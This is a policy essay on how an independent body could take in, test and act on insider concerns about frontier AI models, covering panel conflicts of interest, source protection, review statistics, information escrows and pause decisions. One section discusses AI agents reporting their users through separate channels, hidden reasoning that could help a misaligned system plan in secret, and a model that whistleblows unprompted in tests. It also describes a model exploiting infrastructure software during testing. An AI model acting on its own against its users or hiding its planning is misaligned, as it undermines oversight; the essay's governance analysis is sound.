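To judge a concern about a model, the panel needs someone who has trained or tested large models, and often a security specialist as well. It needs an investigator who can question witnesses and tell a mistaken report from a malicious one, and an employment lawyer who can see when the panel's next step would expose the insider to retaliation. It also needs someone who has run a system for protecting secrets, because good researchers can be careless with documents.

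Seven members could cover the expertise needed: two machine learning researchers, a security specialist, an investigator, an employment lawyer, an expert in handling secrets, and a chair from outside the AI field, such as a retired judge. The two researchers should come from different companies, because members would have to step aside from concerns about a former employer. If both came from OpenAI, neither could work on a concern about OpenAI. A decision on a technical concern should be valid only if at least one of the researchers takes part.

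A larger board would know more but would be worse at keeping secrets. If each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, seven people have about a 7% chance of at least one leak, and forty have about a 33% chance. A large board would also struggle to meet at short notice before a release. The panel can get extra expertise from a pool of about 25 specialists, bringing in one or two for a case and showing them only what they need.

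*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a similar structure for a public body. It called for a core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and four working groups of the same size that could each include up to three people with industry ties. A body that receives confidential concerns should have stricter limits on industry ties, because a company's employee who saw a concern about a competitor would learn that competitor's secrets. Current company staff could brief the body on general questions without seeing any case.

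Schuett and colleagues warn that part-time members may lack the time for a thorough review. The chair and the two researchers should therefore probably work full time, supported by a small permanent staff.

### Who chooses the members

One group should draw up a shortlist after an open call, and a different authority should choose from it. In California, the nominating committee could consist of a retired judge, a nominee of a scientific academy and someone elected by AI company staff. The governor would then appoint members from the committee's list, with the state senate's approval. Companies could point out conflicts of interest but could not veto candidates.

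The committee should publish the shortlist for comment before anyone takes office. Google once announced an outside AI council and closed it a week later, after protests about some of its members. Letting members choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, would keep politicians out, but members are likely to pick people who think as they do.

### Four routes to capture

A body can come to serve the companies it checks even if no one acts dishonestly. Financial ties are the easiest cause to police because they leave records. The chair of the VIGOR committee owned Merck stock and took a Merck contract, and a clear rule would have forbidden both.

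A panel member who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a conflict of interest that leaves no record, because they have received nothing from the company. At the salaries Anthropic pays, the prospect of a job there may be worth more to them than the panel's fee. Only a ban on taking such jobs for some time after leaving the panel addresses this conflict.

Panel members who own no shares in a company and don't want a job there may still soften their criticism if the company decides what evidence they see, because they want to keep receiving it. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI but still has to negotiate for access. Conflict-of-interest rules don't address this dependence, so the panel needs a right to see evidence, and the company must not be able to revoke that right after a critical report.

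A shared outlook among members is the hardest source of bias to prevent. People who trained together and have long agreed about what is dangerous will tend to miss the same things, even if none of them has a financial interest.

### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 applicants to a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel says members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It also says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

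Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Their article also shows how hard it is to find critics with no connections to the panel or its funders, since Dignum had served on the UN group that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article had received Omidyar money. Both connections are disclosed beneath the article.

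*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline. The UN's FAQ, which predates the article, confirms that members had a duty to disclose but not that the UN acknowledged any conflict, so that claim relies on Byline Times.

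Even if the allegation proved weak, the panel had left itself open to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine reports from fully competent panels. A recipient body would be especially vulnerable to such allegations because it could not publish its evidence to answer a critic. It should publish its conflict-of-interest rules before anyone applies and each member's interests before they start work.

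Governments, like donors, can compromise a panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

### When safety donors share an outlook

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage. It notes that scientific bodies usually distinguish this from bias, which is a strongly held point of view. For example, a former OpenAI engineer who has sold all their shares may still consider a risk acceptable because everyone they worked with did.

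Donors who care about AI safety can cause the same problem in the opposite direction. A donor who expects AI to cause human extinction may support experts who agree, and those experts may believe an alarming test result too readily and show little interest in a report that a chatbot is making mentally ill users worse. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of its best-known members. They asked the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, but did not question those members' integrity.

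The same circle may also be lenient towards a company it considers more responsible than the rest. In November 2026 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks signed a statement attacking Anthropic. He wrote that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. Hashim and colleagues quote him as saying that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". Hendrycks was arguing for his own side, and his claim about the groups is hard to check because he did not name them. Still, small organisations with few donors have an obvious reason not to sign such a statement.

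In clinical trials, the FDA advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. Here, that rule would exclude most people qualified to judge AI risk, because they have already said in public how dangerous they think it is. The panel should instead balance these views, so one of its two machine learning researchers should think catastrophe unlikely and the other should take it seriously. No more than two of the seven members should have relied on the same donor, whether a company or a charity, in the previous three years. If members disagree, they can vote and record the dissent.

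### How strict can the rules be?

Every conflict-of-interest rule excludes some people who would have served well. In this invented example, 200 people have the technical skill to judge a concern about a leading model, and one in four of those still eligible under the rules would agree to serve. Each row of the table adds a rule to those above it.

| Rule | People it removes | People left | Would agree to serve |
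|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| No current work for an AI company | 90 | 110 | about 27 |
| No shares in an AI company | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| No work for an AI company in the past two years | 32 | 48 | 12 |
| No recent grants from AI companies or their large investors | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| No strong public view on AI risk | 20 | 8 | 2 |

The panel has three technical seats. Seven willing people are enough to fill them and leave a few replacements. The last rule is too strict because it leaves only two. Only the first rule leaves enough people to fill the pool of 25 outside specialists, so those specialists would have to step aside case by case.

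Counting the people excluded by the two-year rule also underestimates its harm, because the rule excludes those who know current training methods best. A three-year rule would guard better against old loyalties, but the panel's expertise would be in older models.

A rule's wording also affects how many people are eligible. If the shares rule let people sell their shares after appointment, perhaps 20 of the 30 shareholders would do so. If the later rules removed them at the same rate as everyone else, seven of those 20 would remain, raising the number of eligible people from 28 to 35. Jacob Coxon criticised OpenAI while he still held equity in it, so shareholders are not always loyal. But outsiders can verify a sale much more easily than independence of mind.

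### Proposed rules for the panel

1. **Shares.** Members, their partners and their dependent children may not hold shares or options in any AI company the body covers. New members have 90 days to sell and handle no cases until they have. Broad index funds are allowed.
2. **Past work.** Members must have had no job, contract or grant from a covered company for two years, and must step aside from concerns about a former employer for five. The grant rule extends to a company's large investors.
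3. **Later work.** Members may not work for, advise or take investment from a covered company for two years after they leave. The body pays them half their salary during that time unless they find other work.
4. **Terms.** Each member serves a single four-year term, and no more than two terms end in any year.
5. **Removal.** A member can lose the seat only for a serious breach, such as leaking a concern or hiding a conflict, or for being unable to do the work. A judge decides, not the governor.
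6. **Disclosure.** The body publishes each member's interests, with amounts. A separate conflicts committee decides who must step aside.

Morse and colleagues proposed renewable two-year terms for the UN panel. These would keep expertise current, but a member hoping for renewal has a reason to please whoever grants it. Under the four-year rule, a new governor could replace two of the seven members in the first year but could not appoint a majority until the second year.

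The ban on later work is another reason to prefer a statute. California courts won't enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so a non-profit there would probably struggle to hold former members to the ban.

### A levy or an endowment

Hassabis wrote that funding for a testing body would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry. A levy can use the industry's money without letting any company withhold it. If the body needed $20 million a year and the law split the cost among the covered companies in proportion to revenue, a company with 40% of their total revenue would owe $8 million, even if it disagreed with the panel's decisions. The legislature should set the levy for several years at a time and link it to inflation, because a hostile majority could otherwise reduce the body's funding in real terms by leaving the rate unchanged.

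With an endowment, the body would not need money from the legislature. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, the endowment would have to be $500 million to provide the same budget. That is a large gift, but only about 0.04% of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when it went public in November. However, many people who could give that much made their money in AI. If they gave shares in an AI company, the body would have to sell them at once. Otherwise, its income could fall whenever it found a serious danger at that company.

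A levy is the better permanent source of funding, because it doesn't depend on finding donors who will give up all influence. A non-profit that opened before the law passed would have to rely on donors at first. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions for the UN panel, so that no single government's money pays for a particular piece of work. The non-profit could also pool its donations, take no more than 15% of its budget from any one donor, and publish the amount and conditions of every donation.

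## How should the body take in a concern, test it and protect its source?

Even a well-chosen panel with secure funding could get an insider fired by asking a company one careless question. Suppose Ruth is an engineer at an AI company that will release a new model in five weeks. In a test, the model found and exploited a flaw in software that controls water treatment plants. The team couldn't reproduce the result when they reran the test, so the head of safety called it a fluke and left it out of the safety report. Twelve engineers know about the result, but only three of them, including Ruth, were at the meeting where the head of safety decided to omit it. Ruth thinks the decision was wrong, but she isn't certain.

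### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives some idea of what Ruth can expect. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Many of the results are ranges because the interviews and news reports left some facts unclear.

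Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. Between 57 and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and between 43 and 57% suffered career damage. Only four sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost their anonymity.

At least 87% of the people who made reports seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. A recipient body should therefore not dismiss a concern because the person raising it is angry with a manager. At least 40% of those who made reports had doubted that anyone would act on them.

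Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government AI whistleblower office. They want it to pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, and fines to be large enough to deter companies. They would ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people who receive threats. They say the office should accept anonymous tips, have strong computer security and employ enough staff. It should also publicise itself, earn trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

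Most of this would suit an independent body too, except the rewards, because there is no fine to share if the company has broken no law. Paying Ruth's legal costs and any lost salary would be more useful, and would give people less reason to invent concerns.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only notable cases in which the whistleblower got a report out. People who gave up or stayed anonymous rarely appear on such lists, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably well above 13%. The retaliation rate could be too high or too low, because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy but may also silence someone before the case becomes known. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Still, the figures show that retaliation is common enough to plan for.

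### First contact

Ruth should talk to a lawyer before she tells the body anything. The lawyer should not work for the body, because the body wants her evidence and she may be safer keeping it to herself. The body could pay for a few hours of advice through a voucher that doesn't reveal who used it. A lawyer would probably tell Ruth to write down what she saw while she remembers it, and not to copy company files, because copying them would leave a trace and give the company a reason to fire her.

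She should then contact the body from her own device, away from the company's network. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, tells visitors on a work device to leave its site because their employer may already have logged the visit. The first form should ask only what the concern is broadly about, which company it involves, how soon harm could happen and how many people know.

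The body also has to check that Ruth works where she says she does, but asking her to confirm her work email address would alert the company. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a prototype that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for Psst to avoid this. It generates a random shopping list, which the employee emails from a work account to a personal one and then uploads. Anyone at the company who reads the email sees only a shopping list. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, so the upload shows that the message came from the company. The random list shows that the person uploading it arranged for the email to be sent.

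Ruth may prefer not to give her name. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts anonymous safety reports, but its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* says the agency prefers to have a name and telephone number so that staff can ask questions and report back. An AI concern will often raise new questions for weeks, so the body should at least give Ruth an anonymous mailbox that she can check.

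Before a person gives their name, the body must tell them when it might have to reveal it, so they can decide whether to accept those terms. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the agency warns people that a court order, a request from Congress or freedom of information law may force it to identify them. It may also identify them if there is an urgent safety problem.

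### Keeping Ruth's name away from her concern

One staff member, the source officer, should keep Ruth's name on a separate system and be the only person who contacts her. The people judging the concern don't need to know who she is. The NRC works in much the same way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* notes that the NRC keeps sources' identities confidential even within the agency, though its allegations staff know them.

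The source officer should also rewrite the concern in neutral language, because a favourite phrase can identify its author. A second person should check the new version against the original, since rewording could turn "the model exploited the flaw once" into "the model can exploit the flaw".

When the case closes, the body should give Ruth a dated, sealed receipt and eventually delete her name, much as NASA returns a strip to pilots who report mistakes. If the company later fired her, she could use the receipt to prove when she made her report. She would need that proof under a law Ganz and Koch recommend, which would presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report.

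### Secrets and the legal shield

Ruth's concern includes a trade secret (the test result) and a working method of attacking water plants. She should describe the result without the method, because the body needs to know that the attack works but hardly anyone there needs to know how. If a specialist has to examine the method, they should do so on a computer with no network connection and leave it out of their report to the panel.

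Classified information needs a different route. If the test used secret government data about water plants, the body could not lawfully receive those data from Ruth, and she might commit a crime by sending them. The intake form should warn her of this before she types anything. The NRC reminds people of the rules for sending classified material and arranges a suitable setting. AIWI notes that Psst is not the best fit for such cases. The body could refer the classified part to an inspector general and keep the rest. If a few members had security clearances, the body could do more, but the government could then weaken the panel by withdrawing the clearances.

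Existing law would leave Ruth exposed if she told a private body about a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, and would override any confidentiality agreement that forbids such disclosures. The immunity should also cover Ruth's lawyer, the body's staff and the outside experts who see her evidence. Otherwise the company could sue the experts instead. The law should stop a company from using a lawsuit to make the body name its source, and should exempt the body's files from public records requests.

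This protection should cover information that Ruth reasonably believes is needed to explain the danger, but not a copy of the model or a report she knows is false. Bullock and Arnold argue that a designated office with secure procedures would also benefit companies, by making their trade secrets less likely to reach competitors.

### Deciding what is urgent

The NRC sets no minimum threshold for accepting a concern within its remit. A review board decides how much work each one needs, and staff respond immediately to the most serious safety issues. An AI body should also separate the decision to accept a concern from the decision about how much work to do on it. It would read every concern but investigate only some, and Ruth's release date would give hers high priority.

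The body would need enough staff to read every concern it receives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite, and critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift them, or roughly 500 to 800 tips each. A body for a few AI companies would receive far fewer, but assessing a test like Ruth's could take an expert several days.

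### Why one review is not enough

Suppose the body receives 1,000 concerns, of which 20 are grave. An expert reviews each one and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the concern is grave. The expert upholds 18 of the 20 grave concerns, but also wrongly upholds 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 upheld concerns, or about 16%, are grave.

A second, equally accurate expert reviews those 116 concerns without seeing the first expert's opinion, and upholds about 16 of the 18 grave ones and about 10 of the 98 others. About 62% of the concerns that both experts uphold are grave.

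The second review also raises the number of grave concerns the body misses from two of the 20 to almost four. The body could avoid most of the additional misses by asking a third expert to decide whenever the first two disagree.

| Procedure | Grave concerns upheld, out of 20 | Other concerns upheld, out of 980 | Chance that an upheld concern is grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 18 | 98 | 16% |
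| Two reviews that must agree | about 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| Two reviews, with a third to settle disagreements | about 18 | about 19 | 49% |

One positive review is enough for the body to ask a company for more information, but two reviewers should agree before it tells a company that its model is dangerous. If the possible harm is very large, a third expert should look at any disagreement.

These figures hold only if the experts make their mistakes independently. If the second expert follows the first in half the cases, the 62% falls to about 24%. The experts should therefore come from different employers and write down their opinions before they talk to each other.

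The NRC has a formal process for its staff who disagree with the agency on a technical question. A panel of experts with no stake in the issue reviews the disagreement, and a senior manager decides (NRC, 2023). An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the agency's top official. The NRC aims to reach a decision in 135 business days and resolve an appeal in another 77, or about ten months in all. Ruth has five weeks, so her two reviewers should work at the same time and finish within days.

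### Checking the facts without exposing Ruth

Both reviewers could still be wrong for the same reason, because both rely on Ruth's account. The body needs evidence that doesn't come from her, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

If the body asks why the head of safety left the water plant test out of the report, it nearly identifies Ruth. Twelve engineers know about the test, but only three attended the meeting, so the source must be one of those three. If one was on holiday when the body received the concern and another strongly supported the decision, the company will probably suspect Ruth. It may also suspect the wrong person, so a careless question endangers colleagues who never reported anything.

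Before it contacts the company, the body should therefore work out how many people could have supplied each fact in its question. Leaving the meeting out of the question raises that number from three to twelve. The body can raise it further in several ways, though each has a drawback.

**Delay** can help protect the source. If 40 people read a summary of the test over the next three weeks, any of them could be the source. But waiting that long would use up three of Ruth's five weeks.

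If two other employees have reported missing test results, the body can merge all three concerns into one question. It must check that the combined facts don't point to the one person who knew all of them.

The body can help protect a source by asking broad questions. For example, it can ask for every result from the past three months' cyberattack tests, including discarded ones. It should send the same request to every company it covers, every quarter, so that a request doesn't suggest that someone has come forward. The NRC similarly tells staff to address an issue in inspection documents without acknowledging that someone reported it. But a broad request produces more material to read, and a company can hide an awkward result in it.

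A **surrogate** from the body can put Ruth's case to the company's engineers and answer their questions. The NRC lets a manager stand in for an employee this way, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the practice for a government AI project because fear of retaliation has kept people from using such channels. But if the surrogate keeps leaving the room and returning with details that only Ruth knows, the company will work out who is supplying them.

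The source officer should show Ruth the proposed question and let her refuse it. The only exception should be an immediate threat to life, and she should know about that exception before she reports.

Suppose Ruth agrees to the broad request. The company's reply lists the water plant test among 60 others, and the company lets two of the body's experts repeat it. The attack works in three of 20 attempts. If its true success rate is about 15%, a single repeat would fail about 85% of the time, so the failed rerun was very weak evidence that the first result was a fluke. The head of safety may have made an honest mistake, and the body can find that the danger is real without finding that anyone hid it.

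### Telling Ruth what happened

The body should acknowledge Ruth's concern within a day and update her weekly while the release is pending, because insiders who hear nothing will reasonably assume that nobody has acted. The NRC aims to complete its evaluations within six months, tells the person who raised the concern what it concluded, and sends an update if it needs longer. Six months would be far too slow here, but the commitment to report back is worth copying.

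Ruth should also see a summary of the findings before they become final, because she may notice a mistake, such as the experts having tested an older version of the model. If the experts reject her concern, she should be able to ask for a new review by people who did not work on the first one. The body shouldn't show her other insiders' evidence or secrets that she didn't already know, so she may have to accept a conclusion without seeing everything it is based on.

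### If Ruth will not go first

Ruth might be willing to report only if someone else does too. An information escrow would let her deposit a sealed report, which the recipient opens only when a second report about the same matter arrives. Ayres and Unkovic (*Information Escrows*, 2012) proposed this mainly for sexual harassment at universities, where the first person to complain often faces the accused alone. They thought it could also help whistleblowers.

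An escrow also makes each report more credible. If two people describe the same events in confidential deposits, neither can have copied a public accusation by the other, though they could still have colluded. A deposit made at the time preserves details that a witness might later forget.

An escrow has a drawback, which is that some deposits never find a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated how an escrow would affect the chance that a harasser is investigated. When only 5% of victims would otherwise have complained directly, and few of those switched to the escrow, the chance rose by 37%. When 20% would have complained directly, and nearly half of them switched, it fell by 18%. An escrow is most useful where hardly anyone would complain directly, and it can do harm by giving those who would a reason to wait.

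Psst launched its version, the Safe, in January 2025. Time reported that users can speak to a lawyer immediately or ask Psst to do nothing until someone raises a similar concern. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. Psst's co-founder told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that 55 employees had submitted information to a test version in the first year. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that staff were still matching reports by hand in August 2025 while developing an algorithm.

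A Psst lawyer held a key that could decrypt the deposits, so someone could sue to obtain it. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype that removes this weakness by encrypting each report and splitting it into fragments on several independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports match. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains that reports match if they have the same company and issue label, such as "AI safety".

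But nobody can act on an urgent report if it stays sealed until a second one arrives. Suppose each of the other 11 engineers has a 5% chance of making a deposit before the release. The chance that at least one does is about 43%, so Ruth's warning would more likely than not stay sealed until it was too late. An escrow is better suited to a slow pattern, such as repeated pressure to soften safety reports.

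The body should offer to hold a report in escrow until a second report matches it, and ask each depositor to set a date for reconsidering. On that date, it would ask the depositor whether they want to report alone, withdraw or keep waiting. The body should check both reports before it tells the depositors that a match exists or introduces them to each other. Otherwise, a manager could deposit a false report to find out whether anyone had complained. Checking that depositors work at the company wouldn't prevent this, because the manager works there too.

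### Should AI systems be able to file concerns?

AI systems now do much of the work inside AI companies, and they may notice things that no employee does. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a blog post, proposes training them to report misconduct by people or other AI systems. In one of its examples, an AI agent working on a training system discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts. The agent reports this through a separate channel to avoid warning the user.

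The post also describes an agent that finds three cases missing from a safety test. The agent checks the records, learns that engineers replaced the cases with better ones, and files no report. An agent that lacked those records, or didn't check them, would have wrongly accused the engineers. The post acknowledges that AI systems could produce an enormous number of false reports, and that someone could plant evidence to make an AI system accuse a colleague. AI systems might also need private workspaces and reasoning hidden from users, which could help a misaligned system plan in secret. The post quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.7, which says that the model sometimes whistleblows in test scenarios, and that Anthropic did not intend this and considers it undesirable.

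False reports would be a serious problem for a small body. Suppose AI systems filed 100,000 concerns and only one in 1,000 was grave. At the same 90% accuracy, fewer than 1% of the concerns upheld by one reviewer would be grave. Even among those upheld by two reviewers, only 7.5% would be grave, and the first reviewers would have had to read all 100,000.

The outside body should not accept concerns directly from AI systems, which should report to people inside the company instead. An employee who finds such a report convincing could bring it to the body as their own concern. Reports from AI systems should never open an escrow, because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake and shouldn't be counted as independent witnesses.

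This rule fails if the people who receive the internal reports are the ones at fault. A company could deal with that by sending the body an encrypted copy of its AI systems' reports every day. The body would open the relevant ones only after a human insider had raised a concern about the same matter. In Ruth's case, it might find that an AI agent had noticed the missing test while formatting the safety report. The experts would still have to repeat the test, but they would know which records to request, and the request would no longer depend on anything Ruth had told them.

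## What should the body be able to do when it finds a concern well founded?

The body's experts have reproduced the attack Ruth reported, both reviewers think the danger is grave, and the company still plans to release the model in two weeks. The body's options now depend on the powers that a contract or a law gave it before Ruth came forward.

### A ladder of eight powers

| Step | Power | What it needs in law or contract |
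|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question the company | Nothing, but the company can decline to answer |
| 2 | Demand documents | A contract that lists what the company must hand over, or a statute with penalties for refusal |
| 3 | Advise the board | A contract or board resolution that gives the body direct access to the directors |
| 4 | Require a written answer by a deadline | A contract with fixed deadlines, or a statute with fines |
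| 5 | Inform a regulator | The company's advance waiver of confidentiality and trade secret claims, or a statute |
| 6 | Publish a bare statement that a serious concern is unresolved | A right to publish, agreed in advance, and protection from defamation suits |
| 7 | Recommend a pause | A charter that defines a pause and names who must respond |
| 8 | Order a pause | A statute that provides for a hearing, an appeal and penalties |

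The first four steps are private, and a company might accept all of them by contract. There is also precedent for a legal right to documents. GovAI cites American laws that give inspectors access to nuclear plants, banks and meat processors. It also recommends that AI companies give embedded assessors whatever they ask for unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason. The recipient body's contracts could copy that rule.

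In Ruth's case the head of safety has already dismissed the result, so the body should write directly to the directors. Once they have the finding in writing, they can't claim that nobody told them. The company's answer should accept or reject each recommendation, give reasons, and name a senior person responsible for the follow-up.

As the fifth step, the body should take the matter outside the company by contacting the regulator itself. It should do this by a fixed deadline, like those for intelligence complaints, and share its conclusion but not the method of attack.

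A bare statement might read, "A serious concern about a model at this company is well founded and unresolved," with no technical details. The body should be at least as restrained as the agency that questioned AstraZeneca's vaccine figures. Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI is a partial precedent, although that right covers access, not an employee's warning. A statement about a listed company such as Anthropic could move its share price within minutes, so the body should publish when markets are closed, and nobody who knows about the statement in advance should trade the company's shares.

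When the body recommends a pause, it has to specify what should stop. Delaying the release is enough for Ruth's model, because the danger comes from customers misusing it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, so delaying a release would not have helped, and the company would have had to stop the test.

When a release is close, the body shouldn't have to take one step at a time. It could write to Ruth's board today, require an answer in three days, and inform the regulator on the fourth day if the answer is inadequate. That would leave ten days for the last three steps.

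### Advice or command?

Data monitoring committees advise sponsors, who make the decisions, and there are good reasons to copy that arrangement for most of the ladder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. A company could keep sharing evidence this way after a critical report. It would probably be more guarded with outsiders who could halt a release, since any document might then cost it weeks of sales. Advice also does less damage when the body is wrong, because the company may know something the experts missed.

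But a company can ignore advice, and voluntary disclosure has a poor record. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident secret for weeks until outside investigators found it.

A written record gives advice some force. If someone later used Ruth's model to attack a water plant, the victims' lawyers could ask a court for the company's copy of the warning and its reasons for rejecting it. The company's lawyers will know this when they read the warning.

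An order requires more safeguards than a record does. The company must be able to see the evidence against it, answer it, and appeal to someone who did not make the order. These rights conflict with the promise of confidentiality, because the evidence may identify the insider. The conflict largely disappears in Ruth's case, since the experts repeated the test and an order could rest on their result alone. Nobody should order a pause based only on one insider's account.

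For this reason the body should have the first seven powers and leave the eighth to a regulator, which would see only evidence that the company can also see. To act quickly, the regulator might order a 72-hour hold on its own authority and need a judge's approval for anything longer. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests something similar for a government AI project, in which any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. The regulator's hold should stay in force during an appeal so that the company can't release the model before the judge rules.

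### When is a pause worth its cost?

The panel can start from a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the company goes ahead, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *e* the chance that pausing prevents it, and *C* the cost of the pause. The body should recommend a pause if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the expected loss that the pause would prevent. Suppose the experts think there is a 2% chance that someone will use Ruth's model in a serious attack on water supplies, and that such an attack would do $10 billion of damage, counting deaths and illness. A six-week pause to improve the safeguards would have a 50% chance of preventing the attack. The pause would cost $60 million, partly in the company's lost sales and partly in delayed benefits to users. All these numbers are invented.

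The pause would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million. That is more than the $60 million the pause would cost, so the body should recommend it. The pause would break even at a 1.2% chance of an attack.

The panel can also compare pauses of different lengths. In this example a pause costs $10 million a week, and most of the useful repairs take about six weeks.

| Length of pause | Chance it prevents the harm | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Net gain |
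|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20% | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 6 weeks | 50% | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| 12 weeks | 55% | $110 million | $120 million | -$10 million |

### What uncertainty does to the rule

The calculation looks more precise than it is. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attack at 0.2% and another at 5%. With the other numbers unchanged, a six-week pause prevents an expected loss of $10 million on the first estimate and $250 million on the second. If the experts also disagree about the damage, with estimates from $1 billion to $50 billion, the range widens to between $1 million and $1.25 billion. The pause's $60 million cost is well inside that range, so the panel could justify either decision.

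Averaging the two probabilities gives 2.6%, which favours a pause. But this average depends almost entirely on the more worried expert's estimate. If the other expert lowered their estimate from 0.2% to zero, the average would still be 2.5%. A panel that averages therefore gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number.

Very large losses make this worse. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, a six-week pause would pass the test at a probability of about one in 80,000, which nobody can reliably distinguish from one in eight million. Accepting such estimates at face value would lead the panel to recommend a pause whenever a concern involved human extinction, but dismissing them all would keep it from ever acting on the gravest dangers. The company knows the cost of a pause better than the body does and has a reason to exaggerate it.

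It often helps to gather more information first. If a week of further testing would show which of the two experts was right about the probability, the body should ask for that week before it asks for six. If the worried expert was right, the company would complete the six weeks, for a net gain of $190 million. If not, it would release the model after the first week, at a loss of $10 million. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average gain is $90 million, compared with $70 million for committing to six weeks at the start.

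### Triggers agreed in advance

The company and the body can avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand which results will trigger a pause. Several AI companies already have policies of this kind. Painter, policy director at the evaluator METR, describes them as conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). They set out the capabilities at which a company must strengthen its security or other safeguards.

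For Ruth's company, the trigger might be a model that succeeds in at least 5% of its attempts to attack infrastructure software. The agreement would also have to set a minimum number of attempts, or a company could stop testing after the model had failed a few times by chance. A model that succeeds exactly 5% of the time would fail 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time, but 100 in a row less than 1% of the time.

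Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a second set of thresholds, well below those that would stop the work, at which staff must report a result. If a single successful attack had triggered a report to the body, the body would have known about the water plant test without Ruth's help.

Companies are more likely to accept a trigger while nobody knows whose model will reach it first, and they can plan releases around it. But a trigger covers only dangers that someone foresaw, and a company can rewrite a trigger it set for itself. As Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it. The contract with the body should therefore include the triggers and require 90 days' notice before any change takes effect. The panel would still have to use its judgment about dangers that no trigger covers.

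### Amodei's proposal and the reply to it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the strongest of these measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and pacing of the whole industry. Amodei rejected a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

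*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. The government could block releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to keep these decisions from being arbitrary or secret. He also suggested a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successor. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length of this period as 60 to 90 days.

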